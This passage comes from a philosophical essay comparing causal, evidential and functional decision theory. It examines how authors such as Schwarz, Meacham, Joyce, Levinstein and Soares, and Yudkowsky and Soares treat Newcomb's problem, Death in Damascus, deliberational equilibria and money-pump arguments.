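Silence is now much better if the clone stays silent and no worse if the clone confesses. Schwarz calls silence the dominant option, which is right if dominance allows ties. CDT recommends silence unless Twinky is certain that her clone will confess.

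Blackmail works in a similar way. A causal agent who is so proud that she would rather ruin both parties than pay will refuse for ordinary causal reasons, and blackmailers who know this will leave her alone. One could treat the hitchhiker the same way. If keeping her word is worth more than $1,000 to her, she will pay in the city, and she can honestly say so in the desert. The same solution works for Retro Blackmail, provided that the programmers put the pride into the original code, since the researcher will read that code.

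Schwarz says that if he wanted to build a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a causal one that cared about what happened to others. He admits that it would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, whether or not the boxes were transparent. This doesn't worry him, because he thinks such situations practically never arise in worlds like ours.

In 2022, a commenter called James objected under the post that adding desires to fix a theory's results would mean giving up the distinction between goals and strategies. He compared thought experiments to the small tests that programmers run on their code, and claimed that FDT passes them all. Schwarz answered that someone has to decide what counts as passing, and that in his view FDT fails every test in the post.

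James is right that the proposal changes the problem. Soares and Fallenstein stress that their cooperating agent doesn't care about its opponent and cooperates only to get itself a higher score. The two designs would behave differently with strangers. A Twinky who cared equally about every fellow prisoner would stay silent even with one whose reasoning was unrelated to hers, as long as the other might stay silent too. A selfish FDT agent would confess in that case. So Schwarz has shown how a designer could get much of the behaviour that MIRI wants without FDT, but this doesn't settle what a selfish agent should do.

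### Meacham's alternative

The academic work closest to MIRI's argument is Meacham's. He was responding to a 2004 paper in which Arntzenius, Elga and the philosopher John Hawthorne describe agents who do badly because they can't bind themselves. In one of their cases, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her. If she takes infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, and she values expulsion at −10.

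Taking one more piece never turns a finite number of pieces into an infinite one. So if Eve thinks that taking one piece has no bearing on whether she takes the others, both CDT and EDT tell her to accept each piece. She takes them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself to stop after 100 pieces, she would have nearly the whole apple and stay in Eden. The story has no predictor, so the problem of binding also arises outside Newcomb's problem.

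Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind", and that this is not a fault in the agents. Meacham draws from their discussion the general principle that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if the theory gives that result only for agents who can't bind themselves. The commenters who say that CDT can win by precommitting seem to rely on a similar principle.

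He argues that even if we accept this principle, it is a poor defence of CDT. When critics object that one-boxers end up richer, causal theorists sometimes point to cases where followers of EDT end up poorer. In one such case, from Arntzenius, you bet on ten baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, and the Yankees win 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it.

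A causal agent ignores the predictor, backs the Yankees every time, and can expect to finish $7 ahead. A follower of EDT reasons that if she is going to win, she would rather win $2 than $1, and if she is going to lose, she would rather lose $1 than $2, so she backs the Red Sox every time and can expect to finish $7 behind. But if she can bind herself before hearing the prediction, she will commit to the Yankees and do as well as the causal agent, so the principle excuses her losses. It doesn't excuse the causal agent's losses in every version of Newcomb's problem. If the predictor made the forecast before the causal agent was born, no commitment the agent makes can influence it, so she takes both boxes and gets $1,000 even if she can bind herself.

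Meacham still rejects the principle. He argues that problems where you can bind yourself are different from problems where you can't, so a theory's success in the former doesn't excuse its failure in the latter. He points out that it would also be good to be omniscient, but we don't ignore a theory's bad recommendations to people who aren't. The excuse would work if every theory failed without binding, but he constructs one that doesn't.

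His "cohesive decision theory" tells agents to do what they would have bound themselves to do. It evaluates strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face. For a strategy S:

U(S) = Σ P₀(w : S) × V₀(w)

P₀(w : S) is the probability the agent initially gave to the possible world w on the supposition that she would follow S, and V₀(w) is how much she initially valued w. She uses these initial probabilities and values to find the best strategy, then performs the act it assigns to her present situation. She uses what she has learned since then to identify which part of the strategy applies, but not to re-rank the strategies. The supposition can be causal or evidential, so the theory has two versions.

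The obvious objection is that an agent should do what seems reasonable given what she believes now, not what she believed at the start. Meacham replies that this begs the question if "reasonable" means what standard decision theory recommends. He thinks we should judge the theory by its verdicts on cases. He also suggests taking the initial probabilities to be those an agent should have with no evidence, since using the beliefs she happened to start with seems arbitrary.

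Soares and Fallenstein describe this proposal as similar to updateless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT that Wei Dai posted on LessWrong in 2009. The proposal lacks FDT's idea that a choice sets the output of a function wherever anyone runs or predicts it. An agent following the causal version would therefore presumably still take both boxes if the prediction was made before the agent existed. Yudkowsky and Soares list Meacham among those with ideas reminiscent of FDT, but they don't mention his argument about binding, which answers the commenters' complaint better than anything in their paper.

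## Do the papers ignore ratifiability and changes of mind during deliberation?

In Newcomb's problem, CDT's advice doesn't depend on what the agent expects to do, because taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever she believes. In some other problems, the advice does depend on what she expects to do, so it can change while she deliberates. A critic who applies CDT only to her initial beliefs may then attribute to CDT a choice that it would no longer recommend by the time she acted.

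Schwarz makes this complaint about Ahmed in *Dicing with death*, and he thinks almost every apparent counterexample to CDT has the same fault. MIRI's writers did not ignore the causal theorists who study how such deliberations end, though it would be a serious charge against them if they had. Both *Functional Decision Theory* and the draft of *Cheating Death in Damascus* explain a leading causal account of the subject and then argue that it fails.

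### An appointment with Death

The usual example comes from a story that Gibbard and Harper made popular. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then tells the man that he will come for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo that night, and Death finds him there the next day. Death was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

Yudkowsky and Soares turn this into a decision problem. Death predicts people perfectly and goes to the place written in his appointment book. Carl, who follows CDT, values survival at $1,000,000. He values not having to flee at $1,000, since most people would rather spend their last night with their loved ones than traveling.

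Let *s* be Carl's probability that he will stay in Damascus. He knows that Death will be wherever he is, so *s* is also his probability that Death will be in Damascus. His choice has no effect on what is in the book, so CDT uses the same *s* to evaluate both options:

Stay: (1 − *s*) × $1,000,000

Flee: *s* × $1,000,000 − $1,000

If Carl is 90% sure he will stay, staying is worth $100,000 and fleeing is worth $899,000, so he packs. Once he is sure he will flee, staying is worth $1,000,000 and fleeing is worth −$1,000, so he unpacks. Now he is sure he will stay, which gives him a reason to pack again.

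Yudkowsky and Soares list four ways for Carl to get out of this loop. He can ride to Aleppo while still believing that he has chosen Damascus. He can keep revising his beliefs until Death arrives. He can stop after an arbitrary number of revisions and do whatever looks best then. Or he can settle into uncertainty about what he will do and let a process he can't predict make the choice. They think Carl should obviously stay, because he will die in either city and staying saves him $1,000. Followers of EDT and FDT both stay.

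The loop represents CDT fairly. Gibbard and Harper themselves called the theory "unstable" in this case, and Yudkowsky and Soares quote their explanation that any reason the man has for thinking he will go to one city is a reason for going to the other. Yudkowsky and Soares overstate slightly in saying that every state of belief Carl could be in is inconsistent on reflection. As they explain in their next paragraph, the fourth way out leads to a consistent state.

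### From Jeffrey to Joyce

Richard Jeffrey, who defended EDT, proposed a test for choices that undermine themselves. He called an act ratifiable if it still looks best when you suppose that you have decided to do it. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, credits him with introducing the idea of equilibrium into the theory of individual choice in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*.

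The ratifiability test changes what a follower of EDT does in Newcomb's problem. Suppose you have decided to take one box, but you could still reach for both at the last moment. Your decision is evidence that box B is full, so you think it is 99% likely to be full. Taking one box is then worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $991,000, so the decision to take one box is not ratifiable. If you have decided to take both, you think box B is only 1% likely to be full. Taking both is then worth $11,000 and taking one is worth $10,000, so this decision is ratifiable. A follower of EDT who accepts only ratifiable decisions therefore takes both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares report this in a footnote, and add that the procedure also lets her smoke in the smoking lesion.

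In Death in Damascus, neither act is ratifiable, so ratifiability gives a causal theorist no answer. Once you have decided either to stay or to flee, you should do the other. Skyrms's 1990 book, *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*, offered a way to handle such cases by treating deliberation as a process that can settle down. Arntzenius in 2008 and Joyce in 2012 built their own forms of deliberational CDT on this model.

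Levinstein and Soares explain Joyce's form in some detail. They use the same proportions as Yudkowsky and Soares on a smaller scale, with survival worth $1,000 and flight costing $1. An agent who starts out 90% sure of staying values staying at $100 and fleeing at $899. Levinstein and Soares say it is "premature" to conclude from this that CDT tells her to flee, and they give Joyce's reason. The agent believes she does whatever has the highest expected utility, so finding that fleeing looks better should make her more confident that she will flee, and therefore more confident that Death is in Aleppo. Her first calculation left this evidence out, although she could have used it without giving anything up. She should revise her beliefs and calculate again.

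Joyce's procedure requires her to become more confident of an act that looks better without becoming certain of it at once, since otherwise she would just repeat Carl's loop. With Yudkowsky and Soares's figures, some of the points she could pass through are:

| Probability of staying | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $100,000 | $899,000 |
| 70% | $300,000 | $699,000 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $499,000 |
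| 50.05% | $499,500 | $499,500 |

At 90% and 70%, fleeing looks better, so her probability of staying falls. At 50%, staying looks slightly better because it saves the cost of the camel, so the probability rises. It stops changing when the two values are equal:

(1 − *s*) × $1,000,000 = *s* × $1,000,000 − $1,000

2,000,000 × *s* = 1,001,000

*s* = 0.5005

Both papers give this figure and credit the procedure to Joyce. Yudkowsky and Soares correctly describe the result as a state in which Carl is indifferent among all the acts he thinks he might perform. The complaint that they left out deliberational CDT is wrong.

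Their account of what Carl does next is less reliable. They say that if he follows Joyce's procedure, he will use a pseudorandom source to stay 50.05% of the time and flee 49.95% of the time. But according to Levinstein and Soares, Joyce says only that the agent may go to either city. Levinstein and Soares add randomising themselves as an extra option, "for the sake of generality". Someone can be 50.05% confident that she will stay without using a device with that bias to choose. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, also separates this kind of confidence from randomising. He argues that Arntzenius and David Wallace defend CDT with a process of deliberation that ends in a "mixed" decision, and that they calculate expected utilities incorrectly for many of the relevant cases. He then tentatively defends Joyce's proposal as an alternative.

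Yudkowsky and Soares have therefore treated two causal theories as one. The misattribution is small, and correcting it does not defeat their criticism. They object that Carl will flee about half the time, wasting $1,000 when he does. If they had followed Joyce more closely, they would have said that he is permitted to waste it, which is hardly more attractive. Levinstein and Soares make the objection in this form. They ask why you should pay for the journey when you are certain to die at the end of it, and they find it "cold comfort" that you would have lived if you had gone to the other city.

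(They also make a slip about the randomising. If the agent used a coin that was 60% likely to make her stay, they say, staying would look more attractive to her. In fact staying would be worth 400 and fleeing 599. The coin would still be the wrong one to use, which is what they wanted to show.)

### The button that kills psychopaths

Deliberation matters most to CDT's reputation in a case that Andy Egan published as a counterexample in 2007. You can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. You would like to live in a world without them, but you would much rather live with them than die. You are confident that you are not a psychopath and that only a psychopath would press the button. Pressing it wouldn't turn you into one. Given your initial beliefs, CDT seems to recommend pressing, which most people think would be a mistake.

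Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, gives two reasons to doubt that CDT recommends pressing the button. First, if pressing were rational and you knew you were rational, you would expect to press, and then you couldn't be confident that you weren't a psychopath. Second, even if you began with that confidence, you would lose it once you decided to press. By the time you acted, doing nothing would have the higher expected utility.

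He uses these payoffs:

| | You are a psychopath | You are not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −90 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

If you press exactly when you are a psychopath, your probability of being a psychopath equals your probability of pressing. Pressing is worth 0 when that probability is 10%, since 0.1 × −90 + 0.9 × 10 = 0. So on this version of CDT, you should end up 90% inclined to do nothing and 10% inclined to press.

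Levinstein and Soares don't use Egan's psychopath button case against CDT, although it was already famous. They apply Joyce's procedure and conclude, explicitly disagreeing with Egan, that CDT gets the case "close to right". Their only reservation is that the agent might still press the button with some small probability. They also admit that it is less clear how to model the case for FDT than for CDT. On the reading they prefer, being a psychopath consists in being disposed to make certain decisions, so an FDT agent reasons that she would be a psychopath if she pressed the button, and she doesn't press it. This is a generous treatment of a rival theory, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that they knew only a crude version of CDT.

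Ahmed, by contrast, says in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* that standard CDT recommends pressing, and treats the deliberational answer as an alternative to CDT. Schwarz reports that Ahmed's main argument against that answer adds a second button, B. Pressing B also kills all psychopaths, but it costs a small fee and is no evidence that you are one. If you can only press B or do nothing, everyone agrees that you should press B. If a causal theorist must press either B or Egan's button, A, she should press A, because this saves the fee and has no effect on whether she is a psychopath. If A is better than B, and B is better than doing nothing, then A must be better than doing nothing, and CDT is committed to pressing Egan's button.

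Schwarz replies that the value of pressing A differs between the two comparisons. When a follower of CDT must choose between A and B, she expects to press A, so she thinks she is a psychopath and expects a result of −90, which still beats the −91 she would expect from B. When the alternative is to do nothing, she ends up only 10% inclined to press A, and pressing is worth 0. The argument works only if her beliefs about herself stay the same whatever her options are, which would be strange, because whether she expects to press A should depend on whether she has a better option.

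Ahmed also asks how you could be 90% confident of doing nothing if the two options seem equally good to you. Schwarz compares this to Buridan's ass, the donkey between two equally appealing stacks of hay. Once it has resolved to eat from one stack, it can be confident that it will do so without thinking that stack any better. Schwarz gives another answer for problems like Egan's, where the agent can't stably resolve on anything. Perhaps some process in her mind below the level of reasons has to choose for her, and she controls only how likely it is to choose each option.

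Causal theorists and their critics disagree about whether deliberational CDT is simply CDT or an addition to it. Schwarz thinks that any sensible version of CDT will take account of how a choice affects the agent's beliefs about herself. Levinstein and Soares call Joyce's account both an "extension" of CDT and "one leading version" of it. They also report that its defenders disagree about what it implies. Joyce allows an agent in equilibrium to go to either city, while Arntzenius, as they read him, thinks that CDT settles only what she should believe at that point. The equation that Yudkowsky and Soares use for CDT fits either view because it takes the agent's beliefs as given. They therefore had to discuss deliberation separately, as they did.

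### A mistake about shooting despots

Levinstein and Soares do misstate what deliberational CDT recommends in another case, taken from Joyce. You are aiming a gun at a despot called Alfred. Killing him would improve life in your country by 10 units, and shooting and missing would make it worse by 30. One person in five has a brain lesion that steadies the nerves but makes the hands shake. Eight in ten people with the lesion will shoot, and they always miss. One in ten people without it will shoot, and they always hit.

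At first you think you have a 20% chance of having the lesion, so shooting is worth 0.2 × −30 + 0.8 × 10 = 2. This inclines you to shoot, but the inclination is evidence that you have the lesion, which makes shooting less attractive. Shooting is worth 0 when the chance of the lesion reaches 25%.

Levinstein and Soares conclude that a causal agent will shoot with 25% probability, however strong the correlation is between shooting and shaky hands. But 25% is her probability of having the lesion, and the two are equal only if the correlation is perfect. With Joyce's figures, two thirds of those who shoot have the lesion, and so does one in 19 of those who don't. To be 25% confident that she has it, she must be about 32% inclined to shoot:

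0.32 × 2/3 + 0.68 × 1/19 ≈ 0.25

This is an error about the theory, but their argument doesn't depend on the wrong figure. When they later assume a nearly perfect correlation, she does shoot about a quarter of the time. Nearly everyone who shoots misses, so she scores −7.5 on average, while someone who never shoots scores 0. Levinstein and Soares think doing predictably worse is irrational. A causal theorist who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem already rejects the same argument there and will not accept it here.

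### The random coin

Both papers take their main objection to deliberational CDT from Ahmed. It uses a case in which you can hide your choice from Death by tossing a coin. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, Carl can buy a truly random coin for $1. Death can predict any other method he uses, including a pseudorandom one.

At Joyce's equilibrium, each city is worth $499,500 to Carl. Using a fair coin to choose between them is worth the same minus the coin's $1 price, or $499,499, so he doesn't buy the coin. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $500,500 instead of $499,500, but they use the figure for both kinds of coin, so this doesn't affect the comparison.) In Levinstein and Soares's draft, using the coin is worth $499, which is less than at least one of the cities is worth, for the same reason.

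Yudkowsky and Soares describe Carl's state of mind carefully. Soares's 2014 post had suggested that causal agents overlook correlations. In the later paper, Carl knows that he will die without the coin and that it would give him an even chance of surviving. He turns it down because he compares his options by imagining scenarios in which Death's location doesn't vary with his choice. Causal theorists can accept this description.

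Schwarz has no quarrel with the arithmetic, but he denies that Carl's deliberation would end there. He points out first that the case is a problem for CDT only on one assumption about what Death can predict. Say that survival is worth 10, death is worth 0, and the coin costs a small fee *d*. When a causal agent is undecided, something has to break the tie, and Death may or may not foresee how it will break. The average scores are:

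| What Death can predict | Undecided causal agent | Follower of EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 − *d* |
| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
| The tie-break only | 0 | 5 − *d* |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

CDT does better in the first two rows, and only the third is an apparent counterexample. Both papers state that they use the third. Levinstein and Soares explain that if Death couldn't predict how the agent would resolve her indecision, he wouldn't be the perfect predictor he is in the original story. Using the third row seems fair, since one counterexample is enough to refute a general theory.

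Schwarz argues that in the third row CDT does not recommend being undecided between the cities. In Skyrms's model, an agent compares each option with the value of her present state of indecision, which is usually the average value of the options she is undecided between, weighted by how inclined she is towards each. But if Death will foresee how the tie breaks, she can be certain that her indecision will end in death, so its value is 0. Going to Aleppo, staying in Damascus and buying the coin all look better, so she will not stay undecided. She cannot settle on the coin either. If she were certain of tossing it, she would think Death equally likely to be in either city, and she could save the fee by going straight to Aleppo. So no choice or state of indecision is stable.

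Schwarz admits that this is "a little awkward", but he thinks it has some intuitive appeal. Suppose you must give up both your arms for the coin. If you are fairly sure that you will do so, you should notice that walking to Aleppo would give you a good chance of surviving with your arms. He suspects that people favour the coin because they can see that neither city is a rational choice and assume that some option must be. Perhaps no option is rational, and decision theory provides no guidance here. Alternatively, one could add a rule for choosing among unstable states by how well an agent in each can expect to do. Schwarz says that deciding to toss the coin comes out best under that rule.

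The first step of this argument may not be causal. Death wrote his book yesterday, so being undecided doesn't bring him to the right city. Schwarz values indecision at 0 because it is a sign that the agent will die, yet he values going to Aleppo by what it would cause. He compares this to a case where indecision is painful, but in that case the indecision causes the harm. Joyce's procedure doesn't treat indecision this way, which is why it reaches an equilibrium at 50.05% even though Death foresees everything. Schwarz says that when Death can foresee the tie-break, there is no equilibrium even in the original problem, where no coin is for sale. So Joyce and Schwarz, who both defend deliberational CDT, disagree about what it recommends in the simplest case.

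In his referee report, Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares make "bold assertions" about CDT's verdicts in well-known cases. One of his examples is their unqualified claim that CDT rejects the coin, which he says most causal theorists would dispute. The claim is right for plain CDT and Joyce's version but wrong for Schwarz's, though all he can offer instead is that CDT doesn't license buying the coin or anything else. Levinstein and Soares were more cautious and limited their claim to the versions of Joyce and Arntzenius. But they dismissed in a single sentence the idea that CDT gives no verdict in unstable problems, on the ground that a general theory of rational action ought to give one. That idea is close to the answer Schwarz finds most natural, and an argument against it would have served readers better.

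Schwarz himself has not settled on an answer. In the introduction to a later post, he says he has been assuming that defenders of CDT should accept a ratifiability requirement, under which an act is permissible only if it has the highest expected utility given that you choose it. He grants that in some problems no act meets this requirement, and says he isn't sure what to say about them.

### Nothing to settle on at Olympus

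Levinstein and Soares knew that some versions of CDT might avoid the coin counterexample, and they offer Death on Olympus as a more general one. In it, people who climb the mountain get $500 and everyone else gets nothing, although wherever Death is, climbing pays less than going to either city.

Deliberation can't make climbing look best. If you think you are equally likely to go to Aleppo or Damascus, each city is worth $500 and climbing is worth −$1. If you become convinced that you will climb, climbing is worth $500, but each city is worth $1,000. Climbing therefore comes last on deliberational CDT too. Levinstein and Soares call CDT's view of what depends on what "hopelessly impoverished".

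But Carl should go to one of the cities instead only if CDT permits him to choose one, and on Schwarz's approach it doesn't. If Carl decides on Aleppo, Damascus looks better, and vice versa. If he is undecided between them and Death can foresee the outcome, he expects to get nothing, and either city looks better than that. So the problem has no equilibrium on Schwarz's approach, and Schwarz would need an extra rule here too. The rule he suggested for the coin would favour climbing, because someone who has decided to climb can expect $500 and someone who has decided on a city can expect nothing. Anyone who adopted this rule would be using EDT's answer for problems in which causal reasoning never reaches a stable decision.

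Most causal theorists would probably not go so far. Someone who takes both boxes already thinks that a predictor can reward people for a worse choice, and can say the same about the climbers, who each passed up an extra $500 by not going to a city. But one difference between the cases helps Levinstein and Soares. Carl knows in advance that whichever city he picks, he will wish he had gone to the other, whereas a two-boxer who finds box B empty is glad she took the $1,000. Levinstein and Soares say that intuitions about Newcomb's problem are too divided for it to decide the matter, so they chose cases that they expected people to agree about more. That is a reasonable strategy, but calling the cases fatal to CDT treats a disputed verdict as settled.

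### The missing money pump

After discussing the coin, Yudkowsky and Soares say that someone could exploit this kind of irrationality to turn CDT into a money pump, meaning that a follower of the theory would accept a series of offers that together were sure to lose her money. They add that the details are outside the scope of their paper. Readers therefore could not check this serious accusation, and the paper would have been fairer without it.

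Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer published an argument of this kind in "Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists" (2021). Schwarz describes their case in *More troublesome sequential choices*. A seller offers you two boxes at $1 each, and you may buy one or neither. A reliable predictor has put $3 in each box that she predicted you would not buy.

She can't have predicted that you would buy both, so you must think that at least one box is at least 50% likely to contain $3. Buying that box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 to you, and if you apply CDT to those beliefs, you buy it. But the predictor has probably foreseen this and left the box empty. If she is right three times in four, for example, buyers find $3 a quarter of the time and lose 25 cents on average.

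This becomes a money pump if you can pay 20 cents beforehand to avoid the offer. You expect to buy a box and lose more than 20 cents on average, so you pay. You lose 20 cents for certain, when you could have kept your money by declining both offers, as followers of EDT do.

Schwarz says that Oesterheld and Conitzer take "orthodox CDT" to evaluate options by the agent's beliefs before she deliberates. On the version he prefers, an option must have the highest expected utility at the time you choose it. You then couldn't rationally decide to buy a box, because once you had decided on one, you would expect it to be empty and the other to be full. Deciding to buy neither would also be irrational, because you would then expect both to contain $3. So on this version you should stay undecided. If the predictor can't foresee how your indecision will end, you can expect to make a profit, so you shouldn't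 pay the 20 cents, and you will do better than followers of EDT.

If she can foresee it, the problem has no equilibrium. Schwarz thinks that buying nothing is still intuitively better than buying a box, and that the difficulty would disappear if CDT implied this. He can also understand the view that the options are then neither permitted nor forbidden. In that case, if you expect that for some reason you will buy a box, you should pay to avoid the offer. He isn't sure how bad this would be, but he denies that CDT would have permitted the whole losing sequence, since it never permitted buying the box.

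So this pump works against a version of CDT that ignores deliberation, but whether it works against the others is open to dispute. A case in Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* is harder to answer this way. You must take one of three boxes, A, B or C. You can then pay $60 to swap it for the next one along (A for B, B for C, or C for A). A reliable predictor has foreseen both choices. She put nothing in the box she predicted you would end up with, $100 in the next one, and a debt of $100 in the one after that.

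Suppose you have taken box A:

| | Predicted that you would keep A | Predicted that you would swap for B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep A | $0 | −$100 |
| Swap for B | $40 | −$60 |

Swapping is $40 better in both columns, so CDT recommends it. Swapping is also ratifiable, because once you have decided to swap, you expect to lose $60 by swapping and $100 by keeping your box. The same goes for boxes B and C. If the predictor never errs, a causal agent therefore loses $60 every time, while an EDT agent keeps her first box and breaks even.

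Gallow says such results "appear damning" but urges caution. Schwarz says Gallow compares the agent at different times to separate people whose individually rational choices can ruin them all. Schwarz doubts this explanation, because the agent wants the same thing at both stages, which is as much money as possible in total. He thinks the case is closer to Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who puts nothing in the box that a follower of EDT will take first and a $100 debt in the box that a causal agent will take first.

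Schwarz accepts that CDT recommends the swap, although he finds it odd. So Yudkowsky and Soares were right that a predictor can make a causal agent certain to lose money, even if she thinks about her own deliberation. But Gallow's case has no random coin, and the swap is a stable choice, so it doesn't show that the irrationality Yudkowsky and Soares had just described could be used to build a money pump.

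## Is functional decision theory itself a form of causal decision theory?

Yudkowsky and Soares offer FDT as a replacement for CDT, but they sometimes make it sound like a version of CDT. According to their overview, an FDT agent wants to know which output of her decision procedure "causes the best outcome". Later they write that causal and functional decision theorists agree on using counterfactuals and "disagree only about which counterfactuals to consider".

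Schwarz raises this question in the first complaint he published from his referee report. He says that for much of the paper, Yudkowsky and Soares seem to argue that you should take one box because you would get a million if you did. If that is what they mean, FDT is a special case of CDT as Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper, Sobel and Joyce understand it, since they all think an act's expected utility depends on what would be the case if you chose it.

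### How a causal formula can recommend one box

In Gibbard and Harper's formula, causation enters only through how one reads "would" in "this outcome would result from the act". Suppose someone is 99% confident that box B would be full if she took one box, and 1% confident that it would be full if she took both. The formula then assigns an expected value of $990,000 to taking one box and $11,000 to taking both, as FDT does.

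Collins (1996), in *Supposition and Choice*, had already argued that "causal decision theory" is a misnomer. In his view, CDT and EDT differ in how an agent revises her beliefs to evaluate an act. Under EDT, she updates as if she had learned that she will do it, while under CDT, she supposes that she does it and works out what would then be the case.

Collins explains the difference between updating on an act and supposing it with a picture from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Mud covers a table, where each point is a possible world and the depth of the mud is its probability. Updating on an act means wiping away the mud wherever you don't perform the act. Supposing it means sliding that mud to the nearest points where you do. This is called imaging, and it is the method Joyce uses. Philosophers often analyse causation with counterfactuals of this kind, which Collins thinks is how causal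 decision theory got its name.

Everything then depends on which points are nearest. Suppose a player in Newcomb's problem thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both, and wants to evaluate taking one. She could measure nearness by whether box B has the same contents, or by whether the predictor is still right:

| | Before | Updating | Supposing, same contents | Supposing, same accuracy |
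|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box, B full | 49.5% | 99% | 50% | 99% |
| One box, B empty | 0.5% | 1% | 50% | 1% |
| Both boxes, B full | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both boxes, B empty | 49.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000 if the player holds the contents fixed. If she instead holds the predictor's accuracy fixed, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. She uses Joyce's formula in both cases, so the formula alone doesn't determine whether she takes one box.

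But Joyce would not accept the last column. Gallow quotes him as saying that evaluating an act "in the causally relevant sense" means asking what would happen if one did it. Gallow himself says that causal theorists need counterfactuals that hold fixed everything except the choice and what it influences. Causal theorists disagree about how to analyse influence, but nearly all of them think the player cannot influence the contents of box B.

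Schwarz also asks Yudkowsky and Soares to defend their counterfactuals. If box B is transparent and you can see that it is empty, it is natural to say in English that you would get an empty box if you took only that one. Schwarz takes Yudkowsky and Soares to be saying that you would find a million in it. He points out that this is a claim about what an English sentence means, so replying that one-boxers tend to get rich doesn't defend it.

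They have a partial answer. They describe the scenarios an agent considers as tools for making decisions, like notes on scratch paper, rather than as possible worlds that exist independently of the agent. On this view, they needn't claim that ordinary English usage supports them. But they give up this defence when they contrast a causal agent's answer with what "we know would have happened" if he had taken one box.

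### Acts that never happen

Schwarz then gives two reasons why FDT can't be a special case of CDT after all. The first is that FDT sometimes evaluates an act by considering only scenarios in which the agent doesn't perform it.

Suppose the blackmailer in the blackmail case is a perfect predictor. An FDT agent who has received the threat refuses to pay because, if her decision procedure produced a refusal, the blackmailer would have foreseen it and never made the threat. But in that scenario she receives no threat, so she has nothing to refuse. She therefore judges refusing by a scenario in which she doesn't refuse, whereas in English it is trivially true that if she refused, she would refuse.

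Another of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples shows the same thing in a case where CDT and FDT recommend the same act. You have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether this is true. She sends you a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of these holds:

- You have no termites, and you will pay when you get the letter.
- You have termites, and you won't pay.

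When the letter arrives, causal and functional agents both refuse to pay, because paying can't get rid of termites. Suppose they do have termites, and someone asks what would have happened if they had paid. The causal agent says that he would have had the same letter and the same termites, and been $1,000 poorer. The functional agent says that the predictor would have foreseen the payment and sent no letter, so in the scenario she uses to evaluate paying, she doesn't pay anybody.

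The versions of CDT that use imaging don't allow this. When an agent supposes an act, Sobel's and Joyce's methods give that act a probability of 1. Collins lists the same requirement, which he calls "success", among the conditions that define imaging.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this feature of FDT. In the transparent-box problem, their agent reasons that if her procedure for responding to a full box produced "take both", she would probably see an empty box and never use that procedure. But this conflicts with the general formula that they say applies to all three theories. They explain the formula as giving the probability of each outcome in the scenario where the agent performs the act after making her actual observations, yet in FDT's scenario for refusing blackmail, the agent neither observes the blackmail nor refuses it.

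One could repair the formula by evaluating policies instead of acts. "Refuse if blackmailed" can be an agent's policy even if nobody ever blackmails her. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer to formalise FDT with policies. The repair would meet the success requirement, but it wouldn't turn FDT into CDT, because an agent who had already received the threat would still have to suppose that it had never arrived.

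### A supposition about a function

Schwarz's other reason is that FDT requires an agent to suppose something about a function, not about her act. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe FDT this way, and they have the agent suppose that everything that depends on the function's output changes too.

Schwarz illustrates how far such a change can reach with a case he calls Procreation. You are deciding whether to have children, which you know would make you miserable. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, you probably wouldn't exist, and you would rather exist miserably than not at all. So, Schwarz argues, an FDT agent has children. Some commenters under his post deny that the father's choice could have been the same, since his own existence wasn't at stake in the same way. Schwarz replies that you only need some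 reason to believe the choice was the same. Whoever is right about the verdict, no version of CDT that holds the past fixed would have you evaluate your choice by imagining that your father chose differently.

He therefore recommends that Yudkowsky and Soares drop their claims about what would happen if the agent acted differently, and say only that one evaluates an act by supposing that FDT recommends it. The equation they finally give for FDT in the public version does this by intervening on a variable for the function's output. The public version also still contains the looser descriptions that Schwarz objected to.

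Schwarz also wonders why the supposition has to be mathematically impossible. An agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of person who takes one box, which is an ordinary supposition about her character. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar proposal, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. They reply that the predictor has predicted her actual function, so she would also have to imagine that function behaving differently. This seems right if the predictor worked from a copy of her program, or if she is playing against a twin. But a predictor who studied the agent herself would have found a different function if she had been using one. For that version of Newcomb's problem, Schwarz's suggestion seems enough.

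### What would follow from false mathematics?

Schwarz points out that FDT would be useless if its suppositions worked like those in a proof by contradiction. To prove that there is no largest prime number, mathematicians suppose that there is one, accept that whatever follows mathematically would be the case, and derive a contradiction. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT in fact recommends one box, then supposing that it recommends both would imply that box B was empty, that it contained a million, and that it contained a round square.

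Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They observe that mathematicians can reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two) were false, although either the conjecture or its denial is probably contradictory. This comparison is more helpful for an agent who hasn't yet worked out what her function will output than for the agent they describe, who must imagine that FDT recommends both boxes even though she can be nearly certain that it recommends one. Unlike her, mathematicians who don't know whether a conjecture is true are not supposing something they believe to be false.

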